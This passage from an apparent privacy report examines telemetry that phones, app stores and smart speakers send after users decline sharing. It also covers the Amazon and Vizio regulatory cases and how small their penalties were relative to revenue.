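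Apple did not answer Leith before publication. Afterwards it told The Record (2021) that the report "misunderstands how personal location data is protected", and that Apple does not collect data that can be associated with individuals "without a user's knowledge or consent". A phone number and a serial number can be associated with an individual, so this defence depends on what counts as knowledge and consent. Accepting the terms during setup might qualify on a generous reading, but these users had also declined to share analytics when prompted.

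Beside the "Usage & Diagnostics" switch, Google told users that turning the feature off would not stop the phone sending information "needed for essential services such as system updates and security". Leith still thought the "essential" collection was far more extensive than users would expect.

Both systems are now many versions old, so these numbers are a baseline and not a description of a phone on sale today.

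### Samsung, Xiaomi, Huawei and Realme

Most Android phones also run software from their manufacturer, which has its own consent screens and servers. Liu, Patras and Leith (2023), in *On the data privacy practices of Android OEMs*, tested European models from four manufacturers after declining everything they could. All four phones still recorded how their owners used them.

| Maker | Activity reported after the refusal | Permanent identifier sent when checking for a system update? |
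|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Inserting a SIM card, making or receiving a call, use of several Samsung apps | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Every app window opened, and for how long | No |
| Huawei | Which app the keyboard was used in and how many characters were typed | Yes |
| Realme | Events in one system app, such as its starting up | Yes |

Xiaomi's reports were the most revealing. They included a log of app windows, which can show when someone made a call or used a prayer or dating app, along with the handset's IMEI and advertising ID. The IMEI is permanent, so it can link a reset advertising ID to the old one. Huawei's keyboard data went to Microsoft, which supplied the keyboard.

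Three of the phones, all but the Huawei, also sent their makers a list of installed apps. Such a list can suggest the owner's religion, health or sexuality, and it may be unusual enough to identify the phone.

These results probably understate what an ordinary Samsung sends, because the researchers found that a diagnostic program stops working on a rooted handset when they compared one with an unmodified phone. The results also don't apply to phones sold elsewhere. *Android OS Privacy Under the Loupe* (2023), which examined Chinese versions of Android, found phones uploading personal information that their users may be completely unaware of.

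### Identifiers that arrive before anyone opens an app

Leith (2025), in *Cookies, Identifiers and Other Data That Google Silently Stores on Android Handsets*, studied Google again, this time examining the data its servers stored on a Pixel 7 running Android 14 as well as the data they received from it. After a factory reset, the phone stored several identifiers before any Google app was opened. One was the Android ID, a lasting number that Google's software includes in many of its later messages. After he signed in, the phone also stored an advertising cookie that Google's server sent in reply to a request linked to the account.

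Storing an identifier lets a company connect messages that would otherwise look unrelated, even though the storage itself isn't collection. Hundreds of anonymous reports a day reveal little about anyone separately, but if they all carry the same number, the company can combine them into a record of one person's activity.

Leith went through the setup once refusing location, scanning and diagnostics and once accepting all three, and saw no great difference in what the phone stored. This does not show that the three switches failed, because none of them mentions stored identifiers. An owner can refuse all three without ever being asked about those identifiers. Leith left Google's account-level Web & App Activity switch on, so the test cannot show whether turning it off would have helped.

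Leith invited Google to correct mistakes, and it pointed out none. It told him that it would not comment on the legal aspects, and it did not say whether it planned any changes.

### What the App Store reports

In November 2022, developers Tommy Mysk and Talal Haj Bakry, who publish together as Mysk, reported that the iPhone's App Store sent Apple a detailed record of what users looked at and tapped, even after they had turned off the sharing of iPhone analytics. The developers then found that the record included an identifier tied to the user's Apple account.

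*Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (Leith, 2026) describes the same behaviour on later software in much more detail. Leith had chosen "Don't Share" for iPhone Analytics and turned off personalised adverts. When he searched for a prayer app called Muslim Pro, the App Store reported the search as he typed it, first "m", then "mu", then "mus". It then reported the adverts he saw, the one he tapped, and when he installed and opened the app. Most of these reports carried identifiers for both his account and his phone.

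Leith also objects that Apple chose adverts to match his searches, including searches about diabetes and gay dating, and that no setting stopped this. His objection has some merit in Europe, where data about health and sexuality has special legal protection. But Apple says, several screens deep in its settings, that it may use a search to choose adverts even with personalised adverts off. Matching an advert to the words just typed also doesn't require a profile of the user. The account identifier attached to every tap is harder to defend, because Apple doesn't need it to choose an advert.

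Users sued Apple within days of the Mysk report. In September 2024 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, dismissed the claims based on a setting called "Allow Apps to Request to Track", which concerns other companies' apps. He let claims about the analytics setting continue, since Apple had told users they could "disable the sharing of Device Analytics altogether". The ordinary reading of that statement is that nothing about how someone uses the phone will reach Apple, but on the narrowest reading it covers only whatever Apple chooses to call Device Analytics. Leith found the same ambiguity with the iPhone's location software, which kept sending telemetry after he had declined analytics. He could not call Apple's statement false, because Apple does not say which services the setting covers.

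In a 2024 study, Amel Bourdoucen and Janne Lindqvist of Aalto University in Finland examined eight of Apple's default apps and features, including Safari, Siri, iMessage and Find My, and asked iPhone users to restrict what these shared. None of the participants fully succeeded. For instance, declining to enable Siri turns off the voice assistant but doesn't stop Siri from learning from other apps, which has separate controls elsewhere. Decrypting traffic can't reveal this kind of failure, because a tester already knows where all the settings are.

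### An iPhone with location switched off

Leith's other 2026 study examined the two iPhone system programs that handle location, first with location off, then with it on, and finally during four car commutes.

With location off, the phone stopped sending its coordinates, except in one weather request, where they were accurate only to the city. But in 27 hours it made 97 requests about Wi-Fi quality, each including the hardware address of the router the phone was connected to. Apple keeps a database of router locations, and if that router is in it, the address locates the phone to within tens of metres. Apple doesn't mention in its documentation that these requests can reveal the phone's location when location is off.

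Refusing analytics had less effect. In the same 27 hours, the location software sent telemetry 88 times, or about once every 18 minutes. Later, with the phone lying still, it sent telemetry only 52 times in 16 days, so a test that covers only the first day after a reset can overstate long-run traffic. The records described requests the phone had made and did not include locations. Some contained a random identifier that stayed the same for at least 106 days.

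During the drives, with location on, the phone also uploaded batches of sensor readings, including its position to within five metres, nearby Wi-Fi networks, air pressure and step counts. Setup included no question about these uploads, and declining analytics did not stop them. Leith did not test the more specific switches under Location Services, such as "Routing & Traffic", so owners may be able to stop the uploads without turning location off.

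None of the messages from these programs contained an account number, serial number or phone number. This is much better than the App Store's practice, but it doesn't necessarily mean Apple has improved since 2021, when Leith examined the whole system and not just its location software. Apple could in principle still link the records through the IP address or the router's address, but Leith thinks it probably doesn't.

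Leith compared the traffic with seven of Apple's public statements. Most were incomplete or did not address what he saw, and he judged that the traffic contradicted only one. In that one, Apple says the phone itself processes the places a person often visits, which keeps the company from "learning sensitive details about your pattern of life". Yet the phone sent Apple 94 locations, along with the start and end times of visits. The finding assumes that the program that sent this data is part of the feature Apple describes, which Leith infers from the program's name and behaviour.

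### What "Ask App Not to Track" blocks

Apple's best-known privacy setting restrains apps from other companies. Since April 2021, under a system called App Tracking Transparency, an iPhone app has had to ask permission before tracking its user across other companies' apps and websites. "Ask App Not to Track" does two things:

- **It blocks the advertising ID.** The operating system gives the app a string of zeros in place of the real number. The app cannot get round this by ignoring the user's wishes.
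- **It forbids other ways of tracking.** Apple's rules bar developers from using a phone's characteristics to identify it, for example. The phone cannot enforce this, because an app has ordinary reasons to read many of those characteristics, and the identifying happens on a server that Apple doesn't control.

The word "Ask" describes the second part accurately.

Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues tested both parts in *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022). They took 1,759 apps from the British App Store, each in a version from before the new rules and one from after, and managed to analyse 1,685 pairs. They searched the code for tracking software. They also set the phone running the newer versions to refuse all tracking, then ran every app for 30 seconds without touching it and recorded what it sent.

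| Share of apps that | Before | After, with tracking refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the advertising ID | 26.0% | None |
| Contained at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Sent the system version | 79.9% | 86.9% |
| Sent the mobile network's name | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Sent the name the owner gave the phone | 2.5% | 4.2% |

The technical block worked in every app. The rest of the tracking machinery remained, and apps contacted an average of 4.7 tracking servers, up from 4.0. One Google server, which 4% of the older versions and 47% of the newer ones contacted, is enough to account for more than half the rise. Kollnig and colleagues attribute its spread to Google reorganising its developer tools, so the rise does not necessarily mean that trackers were making up for what they had lost. Apps that report the phone's model may not be doing so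 to identify anyone, since developers use the same information to fix faults.

Apple also required developers to describe their data collection on a label in the App Store. Developers of about 22% of the newer apps declared that the apps collected no data, yet 68.6% of those apps contacted a known tracking company's server as soon as they started. A user who relied on the labels to decide which apps to refuse permission would often have chosen wrongly.

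Kollnig and colleagues cite early estimates that between 60% and 95% of people refuse tracking. Television makers can't cite comparable refusal rates, although TV owners have at least as much reason to refuse. The iPhone shows a plain question about tracking in a separate box, and no television in the setup tests did the same for automatic content recognition (ACR).

### Recognising a phone without its advertising ID

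Identifying a phone by its combination of characteristics is called fingerprinting, which is unrelated to the content fingerprints that televisions send. Many phones share each characteristic, but few share all of them. To use invented figures, suppose 1 phone in 50 is a certain model, 1 in 5 runs a certain system version, 1 in 4 uses a certain network and 1 in 10 is set to a certain language. If these characteristics were independent, only 1 phone in 10,000 would match on all four, or 100 in a city with a million phones. An IP address shared by a single household would usually narrow those 100 to one. In practice the characteristics are correlated, since new models tend to run new software, so a tracker would need a few more of them.

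Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps doing something like this. Each contacted a server belonging to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and received an identifier that was the same across apps. The researchers told Apple in November 2021, and Apple promised to investigate. When the researchers checked again the following February, some of the apps still fetched the identifier. Others exchanged messages of about the same size with a new Umeng address, under an extra layer of encryption that hid the contents. The researchers also tested about ten apps on iOS 15 and did not see the behaviour, but that is too few to show that it had stopped.

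The test detected fingerprinting in nine of 1,685 apps, or about half of one per cent. That is a minimum, because the test could detect fingerprinting only when the server sent the resulting identifier back to the phone. If a company kept the identifier to itself, there would have been little to find except details such as the phone's model and system version, which most apps send anyway.

Large companies often don't need to fingerprint. If someone signs in to two apps with the same email address, the companies behind them can match the accounts on their servers. In 2025 researchers also found that tracking code Meta and the Russian company Yandex supply to websites passed information from the browser to the same companies' apps on Android phones. *New Way to Covertly Track Android Users* (Schneier, 2025) relays the researchers' conclusion that this bypassed core protections of both the operating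 system and the browser. Resetting or deleting the advertising ID would not have prevented it.

Apple's rules also largely exempt Apple itself, because they define tracking as combining data across different companies. Kollnig and colleagues saw the App Store send Apple the phone's serial number and an account identifier, neither of which a developer could obtain. Apple told them that it shows targeted adverts only to groups of at least 5,000 people with similar interests, which limits how precisely advertisers can target people but doesn't limit what Apple collects.

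### The lawsuits over idle phones

Two American class actions accused Google of using mobile data that Android owners had paid for while their phones were idle. In the Californian case, a San Jose jury awarded $314.6 million in July 2025, and Google later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. According to Levine, in *Google $350M California Android Data Settlement*, the court held its final hearing in February 2026 but had not approved the deal by the end of July. Toth (2026), in *Do you qualify for the $350 million Google settlement for California residents?*, gives the maximum payment as $100 per person. Even before legal fees, the fund could cover only 3.5 million payments of that size, so most will probably be smaller.

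A federal case covers Android users in the rest of the country. According to Levine's *Google Android $135M Settlement* (2026), a judge approved a $135 million settlement on 21 August 2026, but objectors have appealed and Google will pay nobody until the appeals end.

Leith's Pixel sent about 60 megabytes a month while idle, not counting the overhead that Google wanted included and that a mobile carrier would bill for. That is a small part of most data plans, but the class actions cover millions of phones. The cases are a limited test of privacy settings, because a phone that held its reports until it joined a Wi-Fi network would resolve the plaintiffs' complaint while still sending Google as much data.

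### Separating the telemetry a phone needs

Google defended the traffic in 2021 by saying that it keeps a phone working as intended, secure and efficient. A phone does have to send some data. If it never checked for updates, it would miss security fixes, leaving its owner much worse off than someone whose phone reports its model number to Google. But the defence is weaker than it looks because it treats all the traffic as equally necessary. A necessary message may include fields the phone doesn't need to send, and the maker may need reports from some phones but not from those whose owners declined.

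An auditor who can decrypt the traffic could separate these in five steps:

1. Decline everything, record the traffic, and sort the messages by purpose.
2. Block one kind of message at a time and use the phone normally. If nothing the owner asked for stops working, the phone did not need that message straight away.
3. Keep the block in place for several months, through at least one security update, because lost protection takes time to show.
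4. Let the remaining messages through, but remove or randomise their identifiers one by one to see whether the server still answers.
5. Compare manufacturers. If one of them does the same job with less data, the others could too.

Leith did parts of this on the App Store. He blocked the two servers that received most of the reports on taps and searches, and deleted every cookie except one that Apple's purchase server needed. He could still search for apps, install them and open them. This is strong evidence that the App Store doesn't need the reports to serve its users. The reports could still have slower uses, such as detecting fraud, which Apple lists among its purposes. Detecting fraud is a fair reason to identify the account that installs an app, but a poor reason to record each letter of a search.

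Phones can check for system updates without sending a permanent identifier. Xiaomi's phone did so, while the other three sent one. Liu and colleagues argue that a server needs only the phone's model and software version to determine whether a newer version exists, since every phone of that model gets the same one. A manufacturer might want to release an update gradually, but a phone can pick a random number for that purpose and discard it afterwards.

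The fourth step needs care. A server may reject a message without an identifier only because the maker programmed it to, so the auditor would still have to ask why the maker built the service that way.

Crash reports are the strongest argument for telemetry, because engineers can't fix faults they don't know about, but they don't need reports from everyone. In a 2021 paper, Leith put the number of American iPhone users at 113 million. If only 1% of them agreed to share diagnostics, a fault that struck one phone in 10,000 each day would still produce about 113 reports daily. Volunteers may not be typical, and a rare model could have too few of them, so a manufacturer might reasonably ask owners of that model a second time, but it would have less excuse for collecting the reports from people who had already said no.

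## Voice assistants, where refusing and deleting depend on the company's servers

Leith could still install apps after blocking most of the App Store's reports to Apple, but a voice assistant can rarely answer its owner without sending recordings to the company. Most of the settings therefore concern what the company does with the recordings after it receives them.

### Four controls that sound alike

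Owners can easily confuse four controls because each sounds like a way to stop a company from listening. Amazon has offered all four for Alexa, the assistant in its Echo speakers.

| Control | Stage where it acts | What it leaves running | What could confirm that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muting the microphone | Sensing | Typed requests, and anything already stored | A traffic test while someone says the wake word, or an inspection of the circuit |
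| Not sending audio | Transmission | Possibly a written version of the request | A traffic test |
| Not saving recordings | Storage | Sending, and at Amazon the storage of transcripts | The company's records |
| Refusing human review | Use | Sending, storage and other uses | The company's records, or the staff who do the reviewing |

The mute button on an Echo cuts the power to its microphones, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, so the owner can't use voice commands while the device is muted. The other three controls leave voice commands working.

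A promise not to send audio may not cover the words spoken. A speaker that can process a question about the weather by itself still has to get the forecast from a server, and it may send the text of the question to do so.

Many owners did not know that people reviewed Alexa recordings until April 2019, when Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon employees listened to them. The recordings came with an account number, a first name and the device's serial number, but no full name or address, according to MacRumors' *Thousands of Amazon Employees Listen to Alexa Requests for Improvement Purposes* (2019). Amazon said its staff annotated an "extremely small" number of recordings. That August it let customers exclude their recordings from human review, as Day reported in *Amazon Alexa users can opt out of human review*. Opting out did not stop Amazon from receiving or keeping the recordings.

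### How often speakers record by mistake

All of this matters more because speakers sometimes record people who were not talking to them. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured how often this happens. They put seven smart speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix series, just over a million words. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain. Subtitles told them whether anyone had said the wake word, and they looked for recordings in three ways:

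- A camera watched for the light that comes on when a speaker is activated.
- Amazon's and Google's online histories listed the recordings that the companies had stored.
- A router recorded the traffic, in which a burst of outgoing data suggested audio.

In the American tests, the Harman Kardon Invoke, which used Microsoft's Cortana, had the most false activations, with 54 different ones. A second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod had 51. Each of these totals is about 0.4 per hour of dialogue. The highest rate for one series was 0.95 an hour, for the same kind of Echo Dot during *Riverdale*.

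These rates are probably a little high for audio played once. Dubois and colleagues played everything twice and counted an activation once whether it occurred in one round or both, but the Invoke's rate of 0.4 is based on the length of only one round. Its true rate per hour of listening lies between 0.2, if no activation occurred in both rounds, and 0.4, if all of them did. In a home with four hours of talk or television a day, that would mean roughly one false recording daily.

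Most activations were short. Half of the HomePod's lasted at least four seconds, and a tenth lasted at least ten. At the dialogue's average pace, ten seconds is about 22 words, enough to include a diagnosis or a name. On a summary page for the study, Dubois and colleagues mention rare activations of up to 43 seconds, which they treated as outliers because each happened in only one experiment. They found no evidence that any speaker recorded constantly.

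An owner can't easily prevent false activations by avoiding certain words. "I'm sorry" set off the HomePod, and "pickle" set off an Echo Dot listening for "Echo", but most activations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeat tests. Choosing "Alexa" over "Echo" as the wake word helps more. In their worst series, the two generations of Echo Dot had 0.38 and 0.18 false activations an hour with "Alexa", compared with 0.95 and 0.56 with "Echo".

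Amazon's and Google's online histories were nearly complete. Between 96.4% and 99.3% of the false activations on each device appeared both on camera and in the history. In four cases a speaker lit up but the history had no entry, and in three of those the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. An Echo owner can find most false recordings by reading the history. Apple and Microsoft offered no such history.

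The HomePod was also the hardest to check by measuring its traffic. An Echo Dot's idle traffic peaked at about 9 kilobytes a second, while every command peaked above 15. The HomePod's idle traffic peaked at 146 kilobytes a second, and traffic for some commands never rose above 7. A traffic test of a "do not send" setting would work well on the Echo Dot, but on the HomePod it could miss a recording or count routine traffic as one.

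Few studies have measured accidental triggers since, and *Unacceptable, where is my privacy* (2020) appeared only weeks later. Wake-word software has had six years to improve, and Dubois and colleagues saw signs that the Echo Dots were already adapting, since some phrases that had reliably woken them in November no longer did in February. The 2020 rates show that accidental triggers were a real problem, but they are a poor guide to how often a speaker bought today would wake by mistake.

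Lawsuits over false activations have led to settlements but revealed few new facts. In 2025 Apple settled a class action for $95 million over conversations that Siri had allegedly recorded by accident, and in January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and neither case reached a trial that might have established how often the assistants recorded by mistake or what happened to the recordings. Apple's customers could claim up to $20 a device if they swore that Siri had activated during a private conversation, though a HomePod owner with no history to consult would have had to rely on memory.

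### Inferring what Amazon does with voice commands

Researchers cannot follow a voice command once it reaches a company's server, but they may be able to see its effects elsewhere. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, looked for these effects in the amounts advertisers bid for ad space. On many websites, advertisers bid for each ad space as the page loads, and some sites run the auction in the visitor's browser, where researchers can read the bids. Advertisers usually bid more to reach someone they know something about.

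The experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and internet address. Nine stood for people with one interest each, such as fashion or pets, and the tenth was a control.
2. On each of the nine they installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps, called skills, in one category. A computer voice then read out the skills' sample commands. They installed nothing on the control and did not speak to it.
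3. They visited 200 websites at the same time from ten browsers, each logged in to one of the accounts, and compared the bids. They did this six times before speaking to the speakers and 25 times afterwards.
4. They asked Amazon for the data it held on each account, including the advertising interests it had inferred.

The bids showed no discernible difference before anyone spoke to the speakers, but afterwards the typical bid was higher for every simulated user than for the control.

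| Simulated interest | Median bid, as a multiple of the control's | Statistically significant? | Did Amazon's data list any interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets and animals | 5.2 | Yes | No |
| Religion and spirituality | 4.0 | Yes | No |
| Connected cars | 3.3 | Yes | No |
| Dating | 3.3 | Yes | No |
| Navigation and travel | 3.3 | Yes | No |
| Fashion and style | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Smart home | 2.4 | No | Yes |
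| Wine and drinks | 2.2 | No | No |
| Health and fitness | 1.9 | No | Yes |

The study's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times higher, compares the highest bid for the health and fitness user with the control's average bid. Overall, that user's bids were not significantly higher than the control's. The six significant results are better evidence, and they remained significant after a correction for making nine comparisons.

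Of the six users who attracted significantly higher bids, only the fashion user had interests listed in Amazon's data. Amazon's files may have been incomplete, since some requests returned no file of advertising interests, even when repeated. Or advertisers may have been paying more for an active account without knowing what its owner liked. The control speaker received no commands, so the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. A second control speaker, used only to ask for the time and the weather, would have helped.

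The adverts themselves are largely inconclusive. Of 255 adverts from Amazon that the researchers checked by hand, only a few seemed to match a user. One of these, for a dehumidifier, appeared seven times for the health and fitness user, who had a skill about air quality. Still, the bids are hard to explain unless talking to an Echo affected the adverts on other websites, and Amazon's files show that it inferred interests from the commands.

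An ordinary traffic test would have missed nearly all of this. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and only 31 contacted an unrelated company, so the test would mostly have shown Echo speakers sending data to Amazon. Iqbal and colleagues found 41 advertisers matching their browser cookies with Amazon's, but the matching doesn't show what information Amazon passed on, if any.

At the time of the research, Amazon's policies did not clearly state that it used Echo interactions to target adverts. Amazon added this to its Alexa privacy pages after the researchers released a preprint. Like Google after the *Rodriguez* verdict, it corrected the description but continued the practice. None of the four voice controls mentions advertising, and someone who stopped Amazon saving recordings could reasonably but wrongly assume that it had also stopped learning from their commands.

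### The recordings that Amazon deleted and the transcripts it kept

Amazon told Alexa users that they could delete their voice recordings "at any time". According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on behalf of the FTC, until mid-2019 Amazon deleted the audio when users asked but kept the written transcripts on its servers and used them to improve its products. The text disappeared from the user's screen along with the "play" button, so anyone who checked would have thought that both the audio and the transcript were gone.

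Amazon also promised to delete location data from the Alexa phone app. In February 2018 it discovered that copies in secondary storage were not being deleted. It wrongly marked the problem as fixed that October, did not take corrective action until September 2019, and kept finding more errors until early 2022. Employees regularly used data from this secondary storage to improve Alexa. The department alleged that Amazon never told the affected users.

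A company can make this mistake without intending to deceive anyone. Engineers copy data into many databases, and a delete button erases data only from those connected to it. That excuse is weaker once the company has discovered the problem, and it doesn't explain why Amazon kept the transcripts, which the department described as a practice, not an error. Whatever the cause, users had "no way of determining" whether Amazon had carried out a deletion request.

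The case also covered children's data. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and by default Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if a child had not used the profile for years. Federal law lets companies keep young children's data only as long as reasonably necessary, and the department pointed out that Amazon needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request. It also alleged that for about a year 30,000 employees could access users' recordings, and that roughly half of them had no business need for that access.

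Amazon disagreed with the claims and denied breaking the law. It said it kept children's recordings to let parents see how their children used Alexa and to improve the service. The first reason justifies keeping recordings for a while, but hardly for years after a child has stopped using the speaker.

Amazon settled for a $25 million penalty without admitting the allegations. That is about 35 minutes of revenue, based on the annual figure of more than $380 billion in the complaint. The other terms of the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023) could matter more, though most have limits.

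| What Amazon must do | Limit |
|---|---|
| Delete recordings, transcripts and the app's location data when a user asks | Does not cover records that Amazon can't reasonably link to other personal information |
| Stop using deleted data to create or improve products | Does not cover products that Amazon created before the deletion |
| Delete children's data from profiles unused for 18 months | Parents can ask Amazon to keep it |
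| Run a privacy programme for 20 years, with yearly reviews | Covers the app's location data, not voice recordings |

The order also forbids Amazon to misrepresent what it keeps, what it deletes and who has access. It counts full transcripts as voice information, so its rules for audio cover them too. The second limit, and the most important for an assistant that learns from its users, is that a speech model Amazon had already trained on a child's voice could stay in use after the recordings were deleted. In announcing the case, however, the FTC said that children's privacy law did not allow companies to keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

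### The setting that Amazon withdrew

From 2021, some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process their commands itself. Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, it had worked only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, Echo Show 10 and Echo Show 15, and only in the United States with the language set to English. Amazon said less than 0.03% of its customers used it. It emailed those customers and, if they still had the option on, switched them to "Don't save recordings".

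The replacement controls storage instead of transmission. Before the change, the recording stayed at home, and a traffic test could confirm that. Now it goes to Amazon, and the owner has to trust the company to delete it after processing the request. In its case, the government alleged that Amazon had broken deletion promises.

The tiny number of users is weak evidence that nobody wanted the option. Most Alexa customers couldn't use it because they had none of the three supported devices or lived outside the United States, and Amazon did not say what share of eligible customers used it. As with the television settings, the people who didn't use the control include those who never heard of it.

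Amazon's technical reason is stronger. It was preparing Alexa+, a generative-AI version of the assistant, and said the new features relied on processing in its cloud. Umar Iqbal, who led the advertising study, accepted that a speaker lacks the power to run large AI models, but told the news service of his university, WashU, that "there are options that are more user- and privacy-friendly". He and his colleagues had suggested one in the study, turning speech into text at home and sending only the text. A large model can answer a typed question, so using the cloud to produce an answer doesn't by itself require sending the recording.

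A recording keeps the speaker's tone, which a transcript loses, and a larger speech model on a server may handle accents and noise better. These are reasons to make cloud processing the default, but not to require it. Owners of the three devices had already accepted any loss of accuracy, and Amazon could have offered them a more basic assistant instead of none.

### What an Alexa+ owner can refuse

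Alexa+ customers can still use the mute button, choose whether Amazon saves their recordings, and choose whether it uses them to improve its services. They can also have recordings and transcripts deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months, or make the speaker play a tone whenever it sends audio. Amazon's help page, as of October 2026, is detailed enough to work out the least that each control guarantees.

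If an owner chooses not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio after processing each request but keeps the transcript until 30 days after the last exchange in that conversation, partly to improve its services. An owner who wants the transcript gone sooner has to delete it separately. In its reply to the government's case in 2023, Amazon said customers could choose "not to have recordings and transcripts saved at all". Refusing to save recordings also disables Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking. Voice ID needs a stored sample of each voice but not a recording of every command, so Amazon could in principle let people save the sample without saving their commands.

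People still review what Amazon calls an "extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions, including to check whether its answers were accurate. The control Amazon describes for refusing this review covers the use of voice recordings. On the narrowest reading, it does not stop anyone from reviewing a transcript or a typed request, and Amazon doesn't address this directly.

Deleting Alexa history removes the recordings, transcripts and typed requests, but Amazon may keep a list of the products someone searched for, the actions Alexa took and any files they shared with it. Keeping some of these records is useful, since deleting a command to set an alarm shouldn't cancel the alarm. That reason doesn't apply to keeping a record of someone's search for a pregnancy test.

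Joining Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. A light shows when the microphone is open for a reply, but someone who answers Alexa and then turns to speak to another person may not see it. The 2020 tests counted words that speakers mistook for a wake word, so they don't measure how often Follow Up Mode picks up speech meant for someone else. A tester could measure this by asking an Echo a question, playing ordinary conversation after the answer, and comparing the recordings in the Alexa app with Follow Up Mode on and off.

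The 2023 order applies to any "comparable successor or replacement service", which should include Alexa+. Under Amazon's current terms, which reflect the order's exceptions, a deletion request may not remove copies Amazon has separated from the user's identity, and Amazon may keep using systems it trained on the data. Because deletion may come too late to keep a conversation out of those systems, an owner who wants to exclude it has to opt out before speaking.

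## What regulators and courts found and what their orders changed

Regulators and courts can make a company produce evidence that a traffic test cannot capture. The US government could therefore discover that Amazon still held the transcript of a recording an Alexa owner had deleted in 2018, which the owner could not have found out. Internal documents show what the company knew about a setting, as Google's staff emails did. Server records show what it stored, under which identifier, and whether anyone deleted it. Employees who testify under oath about how the system works risk prosecution if they lie.

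Investigators usually need a reason to start, though, and most companies settle before the public sees much of the evidence.

### What counts as deception

Most American cases about privacy settings turn on whether the company deceived people. The FTC set out its test in a 1983 policy statement, which comes down to three questions:

1. Did the company say, do or leave out something that was likely to mislead people?
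2. Would it have misled someone who was acting reasonably in the circumstances?
3. Was it likely to affect what that person chose to do?

If the answer to all three is yes, the practice is deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Under the test, the ordinary reading of a setting also counts for more than the narrowest one, so a label can be literally true and still deceptive.

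The FTC can also call a practice unfair, even if the company said nothing misleading. It then has to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It accused Vizio of both deception and unfairness.

### The case against Vizio

Vizio began selling televisions with automatic content recognition (ACR) switched on in February 2014, and added the software to older sets remotely. The FTC and New Jersey put the number of these televisions at 11 million when they announced their case in February 2017. They alleged that the software captured second-by-second information about the video on screen, according to the law firm Hunton. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that Vizio also collected each set's hardware address, nearby Wi-Fi access points and signal strength. The Wi-Fi data can help locate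 a home, as could the router addresses in Leith's iPhone tests.

The setting that controlled the tracking was called "Smart Interactivity". Vizio's description mentioned programme offers and suggestions but not the collection of viewing data, so owners could turn the tracking off or leave it on without knowing about it. In March 2016, during the investigation, Vizio displayed a notice that mentioned viewing data for the first time. The notice disappeared after 30 seconds if nobody responded.

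Vizio said it had never paired viewing data with names or contact details, and the FTC didn't claim that it had. Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chairman, supported the deception claim but doubted that sharing viewing data caused the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires. Her doubt matters because a regulator that relies on deception alone can do little about a maker that accurately describes unwelcome tracking.

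The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2017) contains these main terms:

| Subject | What Vizio had to do | What the order left open |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Explain the collection and sharing outside the privacy policy, and get "affirmative express consent" before collecting viewing data | Whether Vizio could withhold apps from people who refused |
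| Withdrawal | Explain how to withdraw consent each time it asked for it | How easy withdrawal had to be |
| Deletion | Destroy viewing data collected before 1 March 2016, within 120 days | Later data, and older data if the user gave proper consent |
| Honesty | Not misrepresent what it collects, or why | How much it may collect if it describes it accurately |
| Checks | Get an independent privacy assessment every two years for 20 years | Whether the assessor must record what a television sends after a refusal |

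Because of the gaps in the first two rows, the order doesn't expressly forbid the design O'Keeffe found, in which owners lose the apps if they refuse consent and must do a full reset to withdraw it.

Vizio paid the announced $2.2 million, with $1.5 million going to the FTC and $700,000 to New Jersey. New Jersey suspended another $300,000, less than three cents per TV, which it would cancel if Vizio complied for five years. No other part of the money depended on Vizio's later conduct.

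Vizio's customers also sued. In 2019 a federal court in California approved a $17 million class settlement covering about 16 million televisions, or $1.06 each before legal fees.

### Twenty cents a television

The $2.2 million comes to 20 cents for each of the 11 million televisions. By late 2024, Vizio was earning $37.17 a year from each active account. The last column below uses a purely illustrative assumption that a tenth of that revenue depended on knowing what people watched.

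| Payment | Per television | Equivalent in total advertising-division revenue | Equivalent if a tenth depended on viewing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the regulators | $0.20 | 2 days | 20 days |
| To the class | $1.06 | 10 days | 104 days |
| Both | $1.26 | 12 days | 124 days |

The table shows how large the same payments would seem to a television maker today. It doesn't measure what Vizio gained from the collection, because the company's advertising business was much smaller at the time.

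A company that cared only about money would compare its gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If viewing data is worth $3.72 a year per set, and the company collects it improperly for two years with a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $14.87 per set to make the practice unprofitable on average. For 11 million sets, that is about $164 million, nearly 75 times what the regulators received.

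The consent requirement may have cost Vizio more than the payment did. On the same assumption, Vizio would lose about $10 million a year if a quarter of the 11 million households refused consent. A maker facing such a loss has a strong reason to design a consent screen that few people refuse, and one way is to require consent to use the apps.

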